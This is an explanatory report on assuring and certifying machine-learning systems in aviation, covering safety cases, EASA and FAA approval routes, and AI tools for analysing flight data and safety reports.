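Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a full AMLAS safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2022). SMIRK is an emergency braking system for cars that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. It runs in a simulator, and the team deliberately gave it a very small operational design domain (ODD). They released both the software and the safety case, so outsiders can check the argument for flaws, which is rarely possible with commercial products. The case shows that a team can complete every stage of AMLAS, but it is weak evidence about real roads and even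 weaker evidence about aircraft.

AMLAS suits a team that wants step-by-step guidance, while the Overarching Properties leave more freedom over how to reach the same end. Both depend on the system's hazard analysis. AMLAS, for example, starts from safety requirements derived from that analysis, so a hazard missing there will probably be missing from the AMLAS safety case too.

### The Nimrod review

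On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years, but it failed to deal with this danger.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified.

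Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, warns that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety case format may encourage this confirmation bias. One standard definition, which *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) quotes, requires a "reasoned and compelling argument", and a writer can make an argument more compelling by leaving out doubts.

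Independent review is the usual remedy, but it does little unless the reviewer has the time, knowledge and authority to reject the safety case. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

Writing the counter-arguments, which engineers call defeaters, into the case may help more. Paul and colleagues report that researchers used defeaters to assess doubt in the arguments for three machine-learning systems covered in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025). A defeater for the runway system might be "all three networks could mistake the edge line for the centreline". The developers must then rebut it with evidence, change the design, or leave it in the document as an open doubt. They can still choose weak defeaters, so it helps if someone outside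 the project writes some.

Confidence in the argument is harder to deal with. Suppose a claim needs ten premises and an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Even a small doubt about the argument can also greatly raise a very low estimated failure rate. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the failure rate would then be 10⁻⁵ instead of the target of 10⁻⁹, the average failure rate is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the target. Researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence in a whole argument, but *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) showed that they can give implausible results. For now, it seems better to use rough numbers like these to find the premises that matter most than to give the whole case a final score.

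The older approach of following a standard is not obviously better. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, despite aviation's good record. A claim that software is safe because its developers followed a standard is also an argument, with most of its premises unstated. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

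### Questions for an assessor

An assessor reading any of these arguments should ask:

- What use does the claim cover, and does the evidence come from that use?
- Did the developers test the same weights, filter and downstream software that will fly?
- Could every premise be true and the aircraft still leave the runway? It is worth spending an afternoon trying to write that accident.
- Who looked for missing hazards, by what method, and when did they last find one?
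- Which statements are assumptions, and who will check each of them once the system is in service?
- Where are the strongest counter-arguments, and did anyone outside the project write them?
- Which premise would do the most damage if it were false, and how sure are the developers of that one?
- What result would make the developers withdraw the claim?

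## Getting approval in Europe and the United States

An applicant with a good safety argument must still agree with an authority on the rules the argument has to satisfy. Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished writing those rules for neural networks. Both consider applications in the meantime, but EASA will not yet accept a learned component at DAL A or B, and the FAA wants to start at DAL D. The runway alignment system, which its designers rated DAL A, therefore has no established route to approval from either authority.

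### European law, proposals and guidance

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply directly to aircraft equipment. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends aviation's own law, the Basic Regulation, so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes detailed aviation rules about AI in safety components. Those requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

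The EU changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The change matters less for aircraft, because the runway network has to meet the aviation rules that follow from Article 108, which have their own timetable. The delay may give EASA a little more time to draft those rules. An airline's software for sorting job applications comes under the Act directly, so the airline has until December 2027 to comply.

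EASA is drafting its response to Article 108 under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, include the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies and others, such as aerodromes. EASA has split the work into two proposals. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes the first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, as a set of general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The NPA covers systems that assist people (EASA's level 1) or cooperate with them (level 2). The second proposal will apply the general standards to individual domains. The makers of the runway system would need both, since general standards for learning assurance would not settle how the system fits into the approval of a large aeroplane.

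EASA calls the contents of the first proposal "detailed specifications", which are technical standards that the agency issues itself. They normally take effect through the approvals and binding rules that refer to them, so adopting the proposal would not make it the same kind of law as the AI Act.

EASA's concept paper has even less force because it is guidance on what the agency expects. EASA is using Issue 02 of the paper as the basis for its rulemaking. Proposed Issue 03 also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit facts and rules) and level 3 systems, which the first proposal does not. The first proposal would therefore cover the runway system with a pilot who can override it (level 2), but EASA has published only draft guidance for the version with no pilot (level 3).

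The dates in this table come from EASA and Ryan.

| Document | Status | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 108 | Binding law, addressed to those who make aviation rules | In force |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA had still to publish its responses in September |
| Second proposal, for individual domains | Planned proposal | Still to come in September 2026 |
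| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance | Published March 2024 |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |

### What EASA will accept in the meantime

EASA can approve a novel design before general rules exist for it. It writes a special condition, an extra requirement for a feature that the existing specifications don't cover, and uses a Certification Review Item to record how the applicant will comply. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency has already done this for several manufacturers and suppliers, drawing on the objectives in its concept papers. A special condition binds the applicant, so an objective that is only guidance for the industry can become mandatory for one project.

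For now, the agency limits what it will consider:

- The learned component must be at DAL C or lower.
- Its developers must have trained it before installation by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers.
- It must meet the full requirements of its assigned level. Being a small part of a larger system does not earn it a lower one.

The runway network satisfies the second condition but not the first.

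EASA also wants explanations of the model's behaviour for two audiences. Engineers and assessors need enough technical detail to find faults and justify the design. For example, a heat map of the pixels that most affect the distance estimate might reveal that the network relies on a dark patch of asphalt. Pilots need explanations they can use at the time. For a pilot rolling at 50 metres a second, runway edges drawn over the camera picture would be much more useful than a heat map, which would be no help. Where nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures. This approach is realistic for neural networks, but applicants will want to know how much explanation is enough.

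Approval also depends on the computer that runs the network. If a supplier stops making the processor, the manufacturer has to analyse the effect of a replacement and work out which objectives to reassess. Aircraft often stay in service for decades, so this is likely to happen.

AI tools used on the ground can also need approval. EASA would decide based on whether anyone independently checks the tool's output. Suppose the runway developers used a second model to label their images. They might not need to qualify that model if they checked every label against a separate measurement of the aircraft's position. If they relied on the labels without that check, they would have to qualify the model to a level that matched the risk.

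### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap is a strategy, and applicants will not find detailed certification requirements in it. Bezzecchi and colleagues list its seven principles:

- Work within the existing aviation safety system, and use new methods only where the present ones are clearly inadequate.
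- Assure the safety of AI, and preferably use it to improve safety as well.
- Avoid treating AI as a person. Its designers and developers remain accountable for it.
- Distinguish "learned" AI from "learning" AI.
- Introduce AI step by step, starting with less critical functions, such as advice at DAL D.
- Gain experience first where the risks are lower, for example on experimental aircraft, drones or cargo flights.
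- Rely on standards that industry and regulators develop together.

A learned system's weights stay fixed once it enters service, while a learning system keeps changing in operation. The FAA's first approvals will be for learned systems. This fits how certification works, because an authority approves a design and every aircraft of that design is supposed to match it. If an airline's 100 aircraft each adjusted their runway networks after every landing, the airline would soon be operating 100 different, untested networks.

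In a panel discussion reported in *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace summed up a frozen model as "Same input, same output every time." This makes tests repeatable, but the model will also repeat its mistakes. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing an electric air taxi, argued for something between the two categories, in which manufacturers could periodically update trained models without certifying them again from the beginning. Manufacturers would then have to decide which tests they could safely skip, which is difficult after any retraining.

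The accountability principle will require applicants to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements and that people can understand or oversee them. This could cause trouble, because nobody can trace the runway network's individual weights to requirements. Engineers can still trace its outputs to requirements such as a maximum distance error, and the FAA would presumably have to accept that form of traceability to approve neural networks at all.

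The FAA uses issue papers to settle certification questions that existing rules don't cover. An issue paper sets out the question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and how they agree to resolve it. The applicant doesn't have to wait for a general rule, and the agency learns from a real design. But the agreement is for a particular project, so the next applicant may have to negotiate much of it again.

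Companies developing other new kinds of aircraft have complained that certification lacks transparency. Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026) describes a bill that would make the FAA specify when a manufacturer needs an issue paper and publish a plan for improving the process. A Senate committee approved an amended version on 22 July 2026. The bill covers air taxis and similar aircraft, so it would help AI developers only indirectly. Joby could benefit, since Durand said its autonomy system uses machine learning for obstacle detection, terrain awareness and navigation without GPS.

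### Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level

The best-documented American case is a function called Recommended Cruise Level (RCL), which suggests the best altitude to fly at. Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally demanding algorithm with a small neural network. Ford told the panel that the function was not new and that the company chose it to test the certification process.

RCL was a sensible choice because it only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them. A poor recommendation might waste fuel, but the pilot still has to check that the aircraft can fly at that altitude and get clearance from a controller. Collins and the FAA classified the function as DAL D, so they could work out what evidence a network needs without putting a flight at much risk.

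Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its contents:

- **Design and use:** the structure of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain (ODD).
- **Data and training:** where the data came from, how Collins selected and prepared them, and the training procedure, tools and settings.
- **Results:** tests showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for an advisory function.

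The FAA reviewed this within its existing certification framework. It held the network to the normal requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger piece of software. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, which explains how the new kinds of evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules. They recorded it in an approved issue paper, number SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. According to Ford, Collins worked directly with the FAA on the project for more than a year.

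An approved issue paper settles how a company will show compliance. The company must then produce the evidence for an actual product, and an aircraft operator has to install that product. Neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues say that RCL has entered service, and there seems to be no public record of an airline using it. The published accounts come from Collins, where Ford and one of Bezzecchi's two co-authors work. The accounts do not give the error rate that the FAA was willing to accept, which is probably what other applicants would most like to know.

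RCL shows that the FAA can agree on evidence for a neural network without writing a new regulation. It is much weaker evidence that the same approach could work for the runway network. At DAL D, a network's lack of readable low-level requirements hardly matters. Collins also had a conventional algorithm that could supply the right answer for any set of inputs. No such algorithm exists for camera images, which is why a network is used.

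### The joint standard

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that applicants in Europe and the United States are waiting for. Their joint committee was formed in 2019 and includes companies, universities and regulators. If it succeeds, the standard could give applicants one method for machine learning that both authorities accept, as DO-178C does for software. It would cover air traffic systems as well as aircraft.

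The standard would add a layer for the machine-learning constituent between the existing standards. Engineers would still use ARP4754B above it, and DO-178C and DO-254 below it. The constituent can contain several separate pieces of software and hardware or be part of a single piece. In both cases, engineers have to confirm that the installed model still performs like the trained one once the pieces are together, because checking each piece separately cannot show this.

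Draft 7 of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the version under review in August 2025, covered only supervised models that stay fixed in use, and only up to DAL C or the equivalent level for air traffic systems. The committee left out information security and human factors. These are large gaps for the runway system, since someone could tamper with its images and a pilot may have to override it.

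The slides also state that a deployed model is software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". This seems odd, because networks are expected to make some errors. But the committee also says that safety in machine learning depends on performance thresholds and accepted errors, so a network appears to count as correct if it stays within the error rate that its requirements allow.

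The DAL C limit may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because it applies to the level assigned to the component. In some cases, ARP4754B lets designers share a function whose failure would be catastrophic between independent components, one at DAL A and another no lower than DAL C. A runway network at DAL C with a DAL A monitor and backup might qualify. The applicant would have to convince the authority that the network and the DAL A components were independent, which would be hard if a wet runway could make both fail.

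The committee has repeatedly missed its dates. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, which the committee was still working through that August. EUROCAE ran its own consultation from 1 August to mid-September, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Applicants therefore had no final text to use, and the final version may not keep all of Draft 7's limits.

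Other documents are meant to fill some of the gaps. EUROCAE's target date for its reports on human factors and information security is also 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and a report on reinforcement learning should follow by 30 June 2027. The standard's working title has changed from "guidelines" to "considerations". DO-178C also has "considerations" in its title, and few software developers treat it as optional, so the weaker-sounding word may not make the new standard less binding in practice.

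After publication, each authority would still have to recognise the standard as a means of compliance. The FAA does this through an advisory circular, and EASA through its Acceptable Means of Compliance. EASA wants the standard to keep covering air traffic systems and the whole development process, and to reflect experience from a wide range of projects, while the FAA has a more basic objection.

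### Whether to assess the process or the finished model

The FAA is concerned that the standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they install. It would prefer evidence that the deployed system meets requirements based on its six characteristics.

EASA starts from the learning process because it considers a model's behaviour inseparable from its data and training. The agency also has to respond to the AI Act, which calls for requirements that apply across many products. With a common set of objectives, companies know what EASA expects before they spend money on a design.

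The FAA's reasons are more practical. It wants to learn from actual applications before it writes general rules, and it has confidence in its existing certification methods. FAA (2023) slides list ease of use in design "without requiring specific engineering knowledge" as one advantage of machine learning, and difficulty of verification as its disadvantage. A team can therefore follow an orderly procedure and produce a network without understanding the problem very well, and evidence about the finished network is a check against this.

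Each kind of evidence can reveal faults that the other misses. The runway developers might follow every step and keep perfect records, but never think of standing water. Only a test of the finished network on a flooded runway would reveal that fault. Or near copies of the training images might end up in the test set. The finished network would then get an excellent score, and only the records of how the developers divided their data would show that the score means little.

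In practice the two authorities' approaches overlap. EASA asks for bounds on the trained model's performance, and it prefers applicants to concentrate on the frozen model that will fly instead of trying to qualify all the tools that trained it. The FAA accepted a description of the data and training as part of the evidence for RCL. The authorities disagree mostly about which evidence should carry more weight and whether general standards should come before or after the first approvals.

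Writing standards first can leave applicants waiting for years, and the people writing them may make poor choices because they have so few approved systems to learn from. Starting with applications lets some projects proceed sooner, but a small company may struggle to negotiate each issue with the agency, and different projects may end up with different requirements. Neither approach yet offers a convincing way to approve a network at DAL A. Testing cannot demonstrate the low failure rates required at that level, and nobody has measured how much a careful learning process reduces the rate of dangerous errors.

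A manufacturer that wants to sell in both Europe and the United States may have to satisfy EASA and the FAA separately. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that this would increase costs so much that companies would probably not use machine learning. They give no figures, and they work for companies that would benefit from a single process. But separate approvals could well add more cost for a neural network than for ordinary software. If EASA found a weakness and the developers retrained the network to fix it, the new weights would differ from those the FAA had assessed, and the developers would have to produce much of the evidence for the FAA again.

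It would therefore be better for both authorities to review the same version at the same time. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States, under which each side can accept the other's findings. Until then, they advise developers to build learned components that can meet whichever authority's requirement is stricter on each point.

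### Approvals since late 2025

Several companies have been trying to get the first approval for a cockpit system with a learned component above DAL D. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to first approve systems that warn pilots they may run off the end of a runway, then systems that detect other aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected formal approvals by the end of 2025.

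PilotEye, a traffic detection system from Daedalean and the avionics maker Avidyne, has the longest public history. Daedalean also developed the landing system that the FAA flew in Florida. PilotEye's neural network searches camera images for aircraft, birds and other hazards and alerts the pilot. AIN (2025) reports that the target for PilotEye and a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, is DAL C, and that one authority is validating the other's work as it proceeds.

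| Date | PilotEye's progress |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Avidyne applied for approval to install it on a list of existing aircraft models, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness* |
| Early 2025 | Certification expected by this date, according to Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* |
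| October 2025 | Still going through certification with the FAA and EASA, according to AOPA, the US association for aircraft owners and pilots |

According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, later suggested that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. There seems to have been no public announcement of a certificate since, for either traffic detection or runway warnings. In September 2026, Ryan reported on demonstrations at EASA's AI conference but did not mention a certified system. An authority could have granted an approval without much publicity, though the first company to get one would have good reason to announce it.

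By October 2025, PilotEye had been in certification for nearly four years, even though it only advises the pilot and both authorities were working on it together. Developers planning a DAL C network should probably base their schedule on PilotEye's timeline rather than on the year or so Collins needed to agree on a means of compliance at DAL D.

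## Using AI to find risks in flight data and safety reports

Airlines can use AI for safety without waiting for an authority to certify a neural network for the cockpit, because much of this work takes place on the ground after the flight. A program that searches last month's landings for unusual ones doesn't control the aircraft, so it doesn't go through the kind of approval PilotEye's makers have been seeking. It can still do harm if it misses a danger or gives analysts too many false alarms to check.

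### The records, and the limits airlines set

The most detailed records come from the aircraft. Matthews, Das and colleagues report in *Discovering Anomalous Aviation Safety Events using Scalable Data Mining Algorithms* that most modern airliners record several hundred parameters about once a second throughout the flight, including the state of the engines and landing gear, and the pilots' commands. At 500 parameters, a two-hour flight produces 3.6 million numbers. *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026) gives a maximum of 2,000 parameters for the quick access recorder, which airlines use for routine analysis.

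Radar tracks contain much less about each aircraft, but they cover aircraft from many operators. Maintenance records show which parts failed and when mechanics replaced them. Pilots, controllers and others also write voluntary safety reports, such as those in the ASRS collection that the USC students used. NASA removes details from these reports that could identify the people involved. A recorder can show that an aircraft descended too early, but it may take a report to learn that the crew misheard a clearance.

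Airlines have long searched their flight data for risks by setting limits on parameters such as airspeed. GAIN's *Application of Smiths Aerospace Data Mining Algorithms to British Airways FDM Data* describes this practice, known as flight data monitoring in Europe and flight operations quality assurance in the United States. When a parameter crosses its limit, the software records an event and someone investigates. Typical rules look for a drop in airspeed during take-off or too much speed at 1,000 feet on the approach.

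These rules, which flag events that engineers call "exceedances", work well for known dangers. Oza and Stephens (2021), in *Data-Driven Safety*, point out that the rules are not designed to find new dangers, and that a threshold may no longer suit current operations. The rules also usually involve only a few variables. An approach that is slightly fast, slightly high and flown with the engines at idle might pass all three limits, even though hardly any other flight combines these conditions.

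### Finding flights that look unlike the rest

Anomaly detection looks for such flights without needing examples of dangerous ones. The MIT thesis *Anomaly detection in airline routine operations using flight data recorder data* developed a method called ClusterAD-Flight, which works roughly like this for an approach:

1. Line up all the flights at the same point, such as touchdown, and read each parameter at the same set of moments before it. With 50 parameters and 100 moments, each flight becomes a list of 5,000 numbers.
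2. Put the parameters on a common scale, so that altitude in feet doesn't swamp an angle in degrees.
3. Compress the lists. Many parameters rise and fall together, so a much shorter list keeps most of the differences between flights.
4. Treat each short list as a point in space, and group the points that have many close neighbours. Each group is a normal way to fly the approach, and there can be several.
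5. Flag the points that belong to no group, and give experts plots of what was unusual about those flights.

The method assumes that most flights are normal and that dangerous ones are rare and different from the rest, so nobody has to define "dangerous". But if every crew at an airline flew the same bad approach, those approaches would form their own group and the method would treat them as normal.

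The thesis tested ClusterAD-Flight and a second clustering method, which looks for unusual moments instead of unusual whole flights. It compared them with exceedance detection and MKAD, a NASA algorithm, on 25,519 Airbus A320 flights. Experts also evaluated the approach on 10,528 A320 flights. Both clustering methods found operationally significant anomalies that the airlines' existing methods could not find.

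This is good evidence that the methods add something. It doesn't show how many dangerous flights the methods missed, because nobody had a complete list of the dangerous flights in the data. The only check was the experts' opinion, which covered only the flights they looked at.

Many unusual flights are also harmless. *Autoencoding Features for Aviation Machine Learning Problems* (2020) applied an autoencoder to radar tracks. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation of the input from them. After training on mostly normal tracks, it rebuilds normal tracks well and unusual ones badly, so a large error marks an anomaly. In one of the published examples, the aircraft had probably flown normally, and the error seems to have come from noisy data in an FAA traffic system.

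NASA has worked on this problem for many years. Matthews and colleagues developed a process at its Ames Research Center that can find events with environmental, mechanical and human causes. Independent experts check the anomalies it finds. Oza and Stephens describe how NASA researchers pick out the interesting anomalies. The researchers run the detector, remove the flights that match known problems, and examine the rest for new problems and false alarms. A stricter definition of "unusual" reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real problems.

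Expert time is scarce, so the NASA team uses active learning. The program selects the flights whose labels would be most useful for training a classifier, experts label only those flights, and the program trains the classifier on their labels. The classifier then classifies each flight the detector flags as operationally significant or not.

The team also looks for precursors, conditions after which a known event becomes more likely. An aircraft that is too fast at the top of its descent may be much more likely to be too fast at 1,000 feet. An airline that knew the critical speed could train its crews to slow down earlier, while they still have plenty of room.

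### Ten precursors in a million flights

Suppose an airline group has records of a million flights, and ten of them contain a true precursor to an accident. A detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. That sounds excellent, but 1% of 999,990 flights is about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alert is real is

$$\frac{9}{9 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100.

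The detector is still useful, because an alert makes a flight about 90 times more likely to contain a precursor than the initial chance of one in 100,000. But an analyst who spent 15 minutes on each alert would need 2,500 hours to find nine flights, and would probably stop paying attention long before the end. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine flights in a million.

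Ranking and a second filter make the task more manageable. The first row below comes from the example, and the other two rest on invented but fairly hopeful assumptions:

| What the experts review | Flights | Real precursors | Real share | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 10,009 | 9 | 1 in 1,112 | 2,502 hours |
| Alerts left by a filter that removes 95% of false alarms and one real precursor | 508 | 8 | 1 in 64 | 127 hours |
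| The 100 highest-ranked of those | 100 | 5 | 1 in 20 | 25 hours |

The airline saves 99% of the reviewing time but misses four of the nine precursors. That might be worthwhile, but only if the ranking puts dangerous flights near the top. Ranking flights only by how unusual they are may not do this, since a diversion around a thunderstorm can look more unusual than a slightly unstable approach. Experts can also review similar alerts together. If 300 alerts come from the same runway in the same wind, one investigation may be enough for all of them.

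Active learning won't fully solve the problem either, because a classifier needs some real precursors to learn from and this data set has only ten. Active learning should work better for conditions that occur in one flight in a thousand.

### Language models and written reports

Analysts also struggle with the volume of written reports. Before language models, they mostly relied on keywords and on topic models, which sort documents by the words that tend to occur together. At MITRE, a non-profit that analyses safety data for the FAA, analysts supply keywords to steer a topic model towards the subjects they care about.

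With a language model, the analyst writes instructions instead. A typical prompt contains the categories, a few examples, the report, and a request to answer in a fixed format that other software can read. The model copies or classifies the relevant passages. To summarize thousands of reports, the analyst has the model summarize the extracted passages in batches and then combine those summaries.

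Matthews (2025), in *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, used a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to look for what pilots and controllers did right in 254,126 ASRS narratives from 1988 to 2024. The search covered four kinds of behavior: anticipating, monitoring, responding and learning. The model runs on local hardware, so an airline could use the same method on confidential reports without sending them outside the company.

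| Heading | Passages the model found |
|---|---|
| Respond | 146,517 |
| Learn | 101,816 |
| Monitor | 48,359 |
| Anticipate | 244 |

The last number looks wrong, because pilots plan ahead on every flight and it's hard to believe that they mention it in fewer than one report in a thousand. The model may have missed most of the examples, but Matthews did not compare its answers with human coding, so nobody can tell. The summaries contain a clearer mistake, since Matthews had asked for good behaviour but one of the "respond" themes for runway events was failure to follow air traffic control instructions. Other themes, such as "Communicate Clearly", are true but would not help an airline decide what to change.

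Experiments that do check the answers give mixed results. In *Large Language Models for Aviation Safety*, Basil trained two older language models to summarise ASRS reports, using 1,107 reports and keeping 111 of them for testing. Basil compared the models' summaries with those already in ASRS. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, the better model scored 0.357 for shared word sequences (ROUGE-L) and 0.610 for similarity of meaning.

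One of Basil's examples shows why similarity scores are a poor guide to safety. Two models summarized a report of a Boeing 737-700 losing engine oil. The summary that named the right aircraft scored 0.842, while the one that called it a 737-800 scored 0.865. The higher score had some basis, because the second summary mentioned that the aircraft was cruising and the first didn't. But an analyst using the second summary to count oil leaks by aircraft type would have counted this one under the wrong type.

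Models also name causes that the report doesn't support. Basil cites earlier work in which ChatGPT identified human factors in ASRS reports with a precision of 0.61, so about four in ten of the factors it named were not on the safety analysts' list. Some of those may have been reasonable readings that the analysts left out. Omissions can be even more common. When GPT-4o coded 200 ASRS reports about drones, it missed 654 factors that experts had found and added 304 that they had not. It most often missed organisational factors such as poor policies, which reporters rarely state explicitly.

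The most careful recent test, *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, uses the NTSB's accident narratives instead of ASRS reports. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) had a very small model extract events, hazards, causes and consequences, and the links between them, from 300 narratives. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (how much of the output is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model found).

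| Model | Narratives | Best F1 for concepts | Best F1 for links |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 300 | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 35 | 51% | 35% |

Both models did worse on the links, which matter most to an investigator because they record what led to what. The larger model's results come from only 35 narratives, which the team did not choose at random. Both models are also small by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of what the best models could do.

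The team also required the small model to quote its evidence. Even with the prompt that produced the most accurate quotations, about 40% of them did not appear word for word in the narrative, though some may have been close. Even a genuine quotation may not support the cause next to it. Nanyonga and colleagues warn that a model can give an explanation that makes sense to a pilot but has no basis in the particular accident. Such errors are dangerous because an expert who is short of time will probably accept them.

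Quoted accuracy figures can leave out some errors. Nanyonga and colleagues describe an earlier system with a causation accuracy of over 95%, but its developers checked only the items it had produced, so missed causes did not lower the score. Counting partial matches can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) trained a Llama model to classify human errors in NTSB data and reached a partial match in 88% of cases, but an exact match in only 18%, up from 4% before the training.

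Invention is less of a problem when the analyst wants ideas. Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, use language models to write hazard scenarios that have not happened, based on ASRS. An analyst might ask for one in which an airliner suffers damage on final approach in clear weather. The tool supplies a set of causes, a story, the most similar real reports, and a plausibility score. In the version that uses a search algorithm to choose the causes, the score is

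$$\pi = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{\delta_k}{\binom{p}{k}}$$

where *p* is the number of causes and δₖ is how many groups of *k* causes have occurred at least once with that outcome. Take an emergency landing blamed on icing and a communication breakdown. If each has led to an emergency landing before, but never both together, the score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a possible 2.

The score counts one precedent as much as a thousand, so it is not a probability, and Mascia and colleagues say the tool does not predict how likely an event is. Adding examples to the prompt raised the share of valid outputs by about 52% on average, while simple fine-tuning lowered it. Mascia and colleagues judge realism by how closely a scenario resembles a real report, which filters out nonsensical scenarios but favours hazards that people have already encountered.

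### Predictive maintenance

Maintenance engineers use the same kind of anomaly detection to find parts that are about to fail. *Assesing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) trained an autoencoder on data from healthy helicopter engines. The autoencoder detected about 89% of the anomalies in the test data, and about 82% of its alarms were correct, which works out to about 20 false alarms for every 100 anomalies.

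A classifier trained on labelled faults did better, separating the two groups almost perfectly. But few operators have that many labelled faults, which is the main reason to use an autoencoder. The 82% would fall sharply in a fleet where faults are rare, as in the example of a million flights. A false alarm in this setting usually leads to an unnecessary inspection, and operators may gladly accept some of those to prevent an engine failure.

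### What authorities and airlines use now

Most of the work described above is research. In 2021, Oza and Stephens wrote that airlines still monitored flights mostly with exceedances. By mid-2026, speakers at an industry forum in Brussels were describing AI in everyday safety work, including analyzing reports and monitoring operations. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), the report on that forum, recommends running a new tool alongside the existing process at first and comparing the results. It also recommends that people validate any output that affects safety.

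The largest American system is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry started in 2007. More than 200 operators now contribute data. FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) describes ASIAS 3.0, a new version that uses machine learning to flag anomalies. It also describes an internal counterpart, the Aviation Safety Intelligence Platform (ASIP), which FAA analysts can query in ordinary English through a language model called "Ask ASIP". The paper gives no error rates for any of these tools.

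After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the FAA told Fox News that it was using machine learning and language models to scan incident reports for other dangerous places. The agency also uses Foundry, a data analysis product from Palantir. According to Newswav's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls*, the head of the NTSB watched a live demonstration of Foundry searching for hot spots across US airspace. Her predecessor, Robert Sumwalt, welcomed the technology but warned against relying on it too much.

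FODNews, a trade site, reports that an AI finding has led to a change in operations, apparently a ban on parallel landings at San Francisco. If this is right, it matters more than another accuracy score, because an analysis can only prevent accidents if someone acts on it. It would still be unclear whether analysts would have found the problem without AI, and whether the change made landings safer.

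No published study seems to link these tools to fewer accidents. The FAA paper says ASIAS "has been credited with dramatically improving the safety of commercial flight", but it cites no study, and most of that record predates the new AI tools. Airlines also changed their training, equipment and procedures over the same years. The research papers instead measure things like how many unusual flights a program found or how well its labels matched an expert's.

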